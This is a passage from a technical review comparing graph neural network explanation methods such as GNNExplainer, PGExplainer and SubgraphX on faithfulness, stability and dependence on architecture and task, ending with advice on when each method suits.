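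Earlier comparisons were unlikely to reveal this. According to Longa and colleagues, the experiments in Yuan and colleagues' survey used only a GCN. A 2022 study by Li and colleagues compared architectures, but only on node classification and only with GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GraphMask. Longa and colleagues suggest that explainers may be adapted to GCNs because researchers developed and tested most of them on that architecture.

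Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound that also depends on the network:

$$\text{unfaithfulness}\;\le\;\gamma\,\frac{1+|\mathcal K|}{|\mathcal K|}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$$

Unfaithfulness is the average change in the output probabilities in the experiments. $\mathcal K$ is the set containing the node and its altered copies, and $\Delta$ is the change in the node's representation when the mask removes everything outside the explanation. The constant $\gamma$ grows with the size of the GNN's weights. Two equally accurate GNNs can have very different values of $\gamma$, so masks that change their representations equally can change their predictions by different amounts. The bound limits only the worst case, but across the nine methods (including two random ones), the ranking by the bound had a correlation of 0.72 with the ranking by measured unfaithfulness.

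Results also depended on the type of task. GIN was the hardest architecture to explain on graph classification but had the highest fidelity on node classification. The way fidelity was measured may account for part of this difference. Removing an explanation can remove the node that the GNN is classifying, so Longa and colleagues used only sufficiency for node tasks, which favours larger explanations.

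The ranking of explainers can change between two classes of the same dataset. Longa and colleagues found that GNNs are often "lazy", learning the pattern of one class and predicting the other when that pattern is absent. On House-Color, with the same GNN, PGExplainer scored 0.99 for green houses but 0.03 for blue ones, where it ranked the correct nodes almost last. SubgraphX scored 0.87 for green and 0.79 for blue. PGExplainer comes out ahead on this GNN because Longa and colleagues' overall rankings keep only the best-explained class, but averaging the two classes would favor SubgraphX by 0.83 to 0.51.

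Which explanation of a prediction scores best depends on the measure. On the Stars dataset, Longa and colleagues gave each trained GNN only the correct explanations, which consisted of one to four separate stars. Every GNN predicted "three or four stars" for all of them. An explainer that perfectly identified the star in a one-star graph would therefore get a high AUC but fail the test of sufficiency.

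The effect of tuning is harder to separate from these causes. PGExplainer's masks were almost constant for six of the eight GNNs on House-Color, as one would expect if its shared network had learned to give every edge the same score. Different temperatures, penalties or training lengths might have prevented this. PGExplainer's AUC on MUTAG has also ranged from 0.533 to 0.873 across papers that used different networks and code. Researchers proposing a new method have less reason to search for good settings for the older methods they run as baselines.

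The method used to turn a soft mask into a subgraph can matter as much as the mask itself. In the movie-review test, Rathee and colleagues compared explanations with the words that people had marked as reasons, about 165 per review. They scored the soft masks directly by the area under the precision-recall curve. They then kept every word with an above-average mask value and scored the selected words by F1, which balances precision and recall.

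| Explainer and GNN | Soft mask, precision-recall area | Words kept | Subgraph, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer, GCN | 0.46 | 168 | 0.54 |
| GNNExplainer, GIN | 0.45 | 410 | 0.35 |
| Grad-CAM, GCN | 0.67 | 175 | 0.34 |

GNNExplainer's soft masks for the GCN and the GIN were about equally good, but the threshold kept more than twice as many words for the GIN, and the F1 score fell by a third. Grad-CAM, a gradient method, had by far the best soft mask on the GCN but the worst subgraph. Which of the two explainers ranks higher can therefore depend on whether a study scores the soft mask or the subgraph.

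### Small changes to the input graph

A small change to a graph can change the explanation without changing the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by rewiring a few of a node's edges and slightly altering its features, then comparing the explanations before and after. Their instability score is the normalised distance between the two explanations, so a lower score means the explanation changed less. On the credit data, they also tested changing only a sensitive feature of the person.

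| Method | Credit default, small changes | Ogbn-arxiv, small changes | Credit default, sensitive feature changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.376 | 0.378 | 0.376 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.375 | 0.376 | 0.366 |
| PGExplainer | 0.364 | 0.381 | 0.348 |
| GraphMask | 0.036 | 0.125 | 0.004 |

If an explainer picks a quarter of the edges at random twice, each edge has a 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% chance of being in exactly one of the two selections. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer score almost exactly this. If the score measures the share of edges on which two explanations disagree, the explanations of the original and altered graphs overlapped hardly more than two random selections would.

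The random starting values of GNNExplainer's mask may also contribute to the instability. Running GNNExplainer twice on the unchanged graph would show how much comes from the explainer alone.

PGExplainer should be steadier in principle. Agarwal and colleagues prove that for GraphMask, the change in an edge's score is at most a constant times the change in the representations of its two nodes. PGExplainer also computes its scores from node representations with a small network, so a similar argument should apply. But stable scores don't guarantee that the same edges are selected. If many edges have nearly equal scores, as in the masks that Longa and colleagues discarded, a tiny change in the scores can replace most of the top-scoring quarter of edges.

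Agarwal and colleagues did not test SubgraphX, so its stability under small changes is an open question. Averaging over 100 coalitions should dampen the effect of a small edit on any one candidate's score. However, SubgraphX reports only the best of at most 20 candidates, so if two have similar scores, a small edit can change the output to a completely different subgraph. Longa and colleagues have some indirect evidence from the Grid dataset, where the same motif occurs in many graphs. SubgraphX gave the edges of the grid high importance on average, but the importance of each edge varied a lot from graph to graph.

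Stability is not always desirable, though. In the earlier example of two interchangeable edges, an explainer might report the first edge. If someone then deletes it, the prediction stays the same, but the correct explanation is now the second edge. Rathee and colleagues raise a similar objection, that a random change may alter part of the explanation itself. A method can also be stable without being faithful. GraphMask was by far the most stable of the four methods on Ogbn-arxiv, but its unfaithfulness was 0.586, compared with 0.431 for random edges.

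### When each one is a reasonable choice

SubgraphX suits graph classification when there are only a few predictions to explain and the reason is likely to be one connected structure, such as a functional group. Its scores on Grid and House-Color remained good across all the architectures tested. It is also the only one of the three methods that works when the user can query the GNN but cannot compute its gradients. Its results on Stars are a reason to avoid it when the GNN has to count patterns. Given its results on BA-Shapes, users should check it on a known case before using it for node classification. They should also check what a feature vector of zeros means in their data.

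GNNExplainer is the better choice for explaining a small number of node predictions, especially if features matter as well as edges. It had the best average rank on Longa and colleagues' node tasks and found most of the added neighbours on Cora. Because its explanations changed a lot under small edits, a user should run it with several seeds and trust only the edges that keep appearing. Its results are harder to predict on graph classification, where it did better with the GIN than with the GCN on Grid-House and House-Color, but worse on Grid and Stars.

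PGExplainer is worth training when a user needs to explain hundreds or thousands of predictions from one GNN. Its results depend heavily on the architecture and the task. On Grid and Grid-House, it did best with the GCN that uses hierarchical pooling and with a Chebyshev network, whose layers gather information from more distant nodes. It did worse than guessing with the GIN. On Stars, it did worse than guessing with all three. These failures are often easy to detect before the results are used. If all the edge scores are nearly the same, the ranking is meaningless. If PGExplainer performs well for one class, the user still has to test the other class separately.
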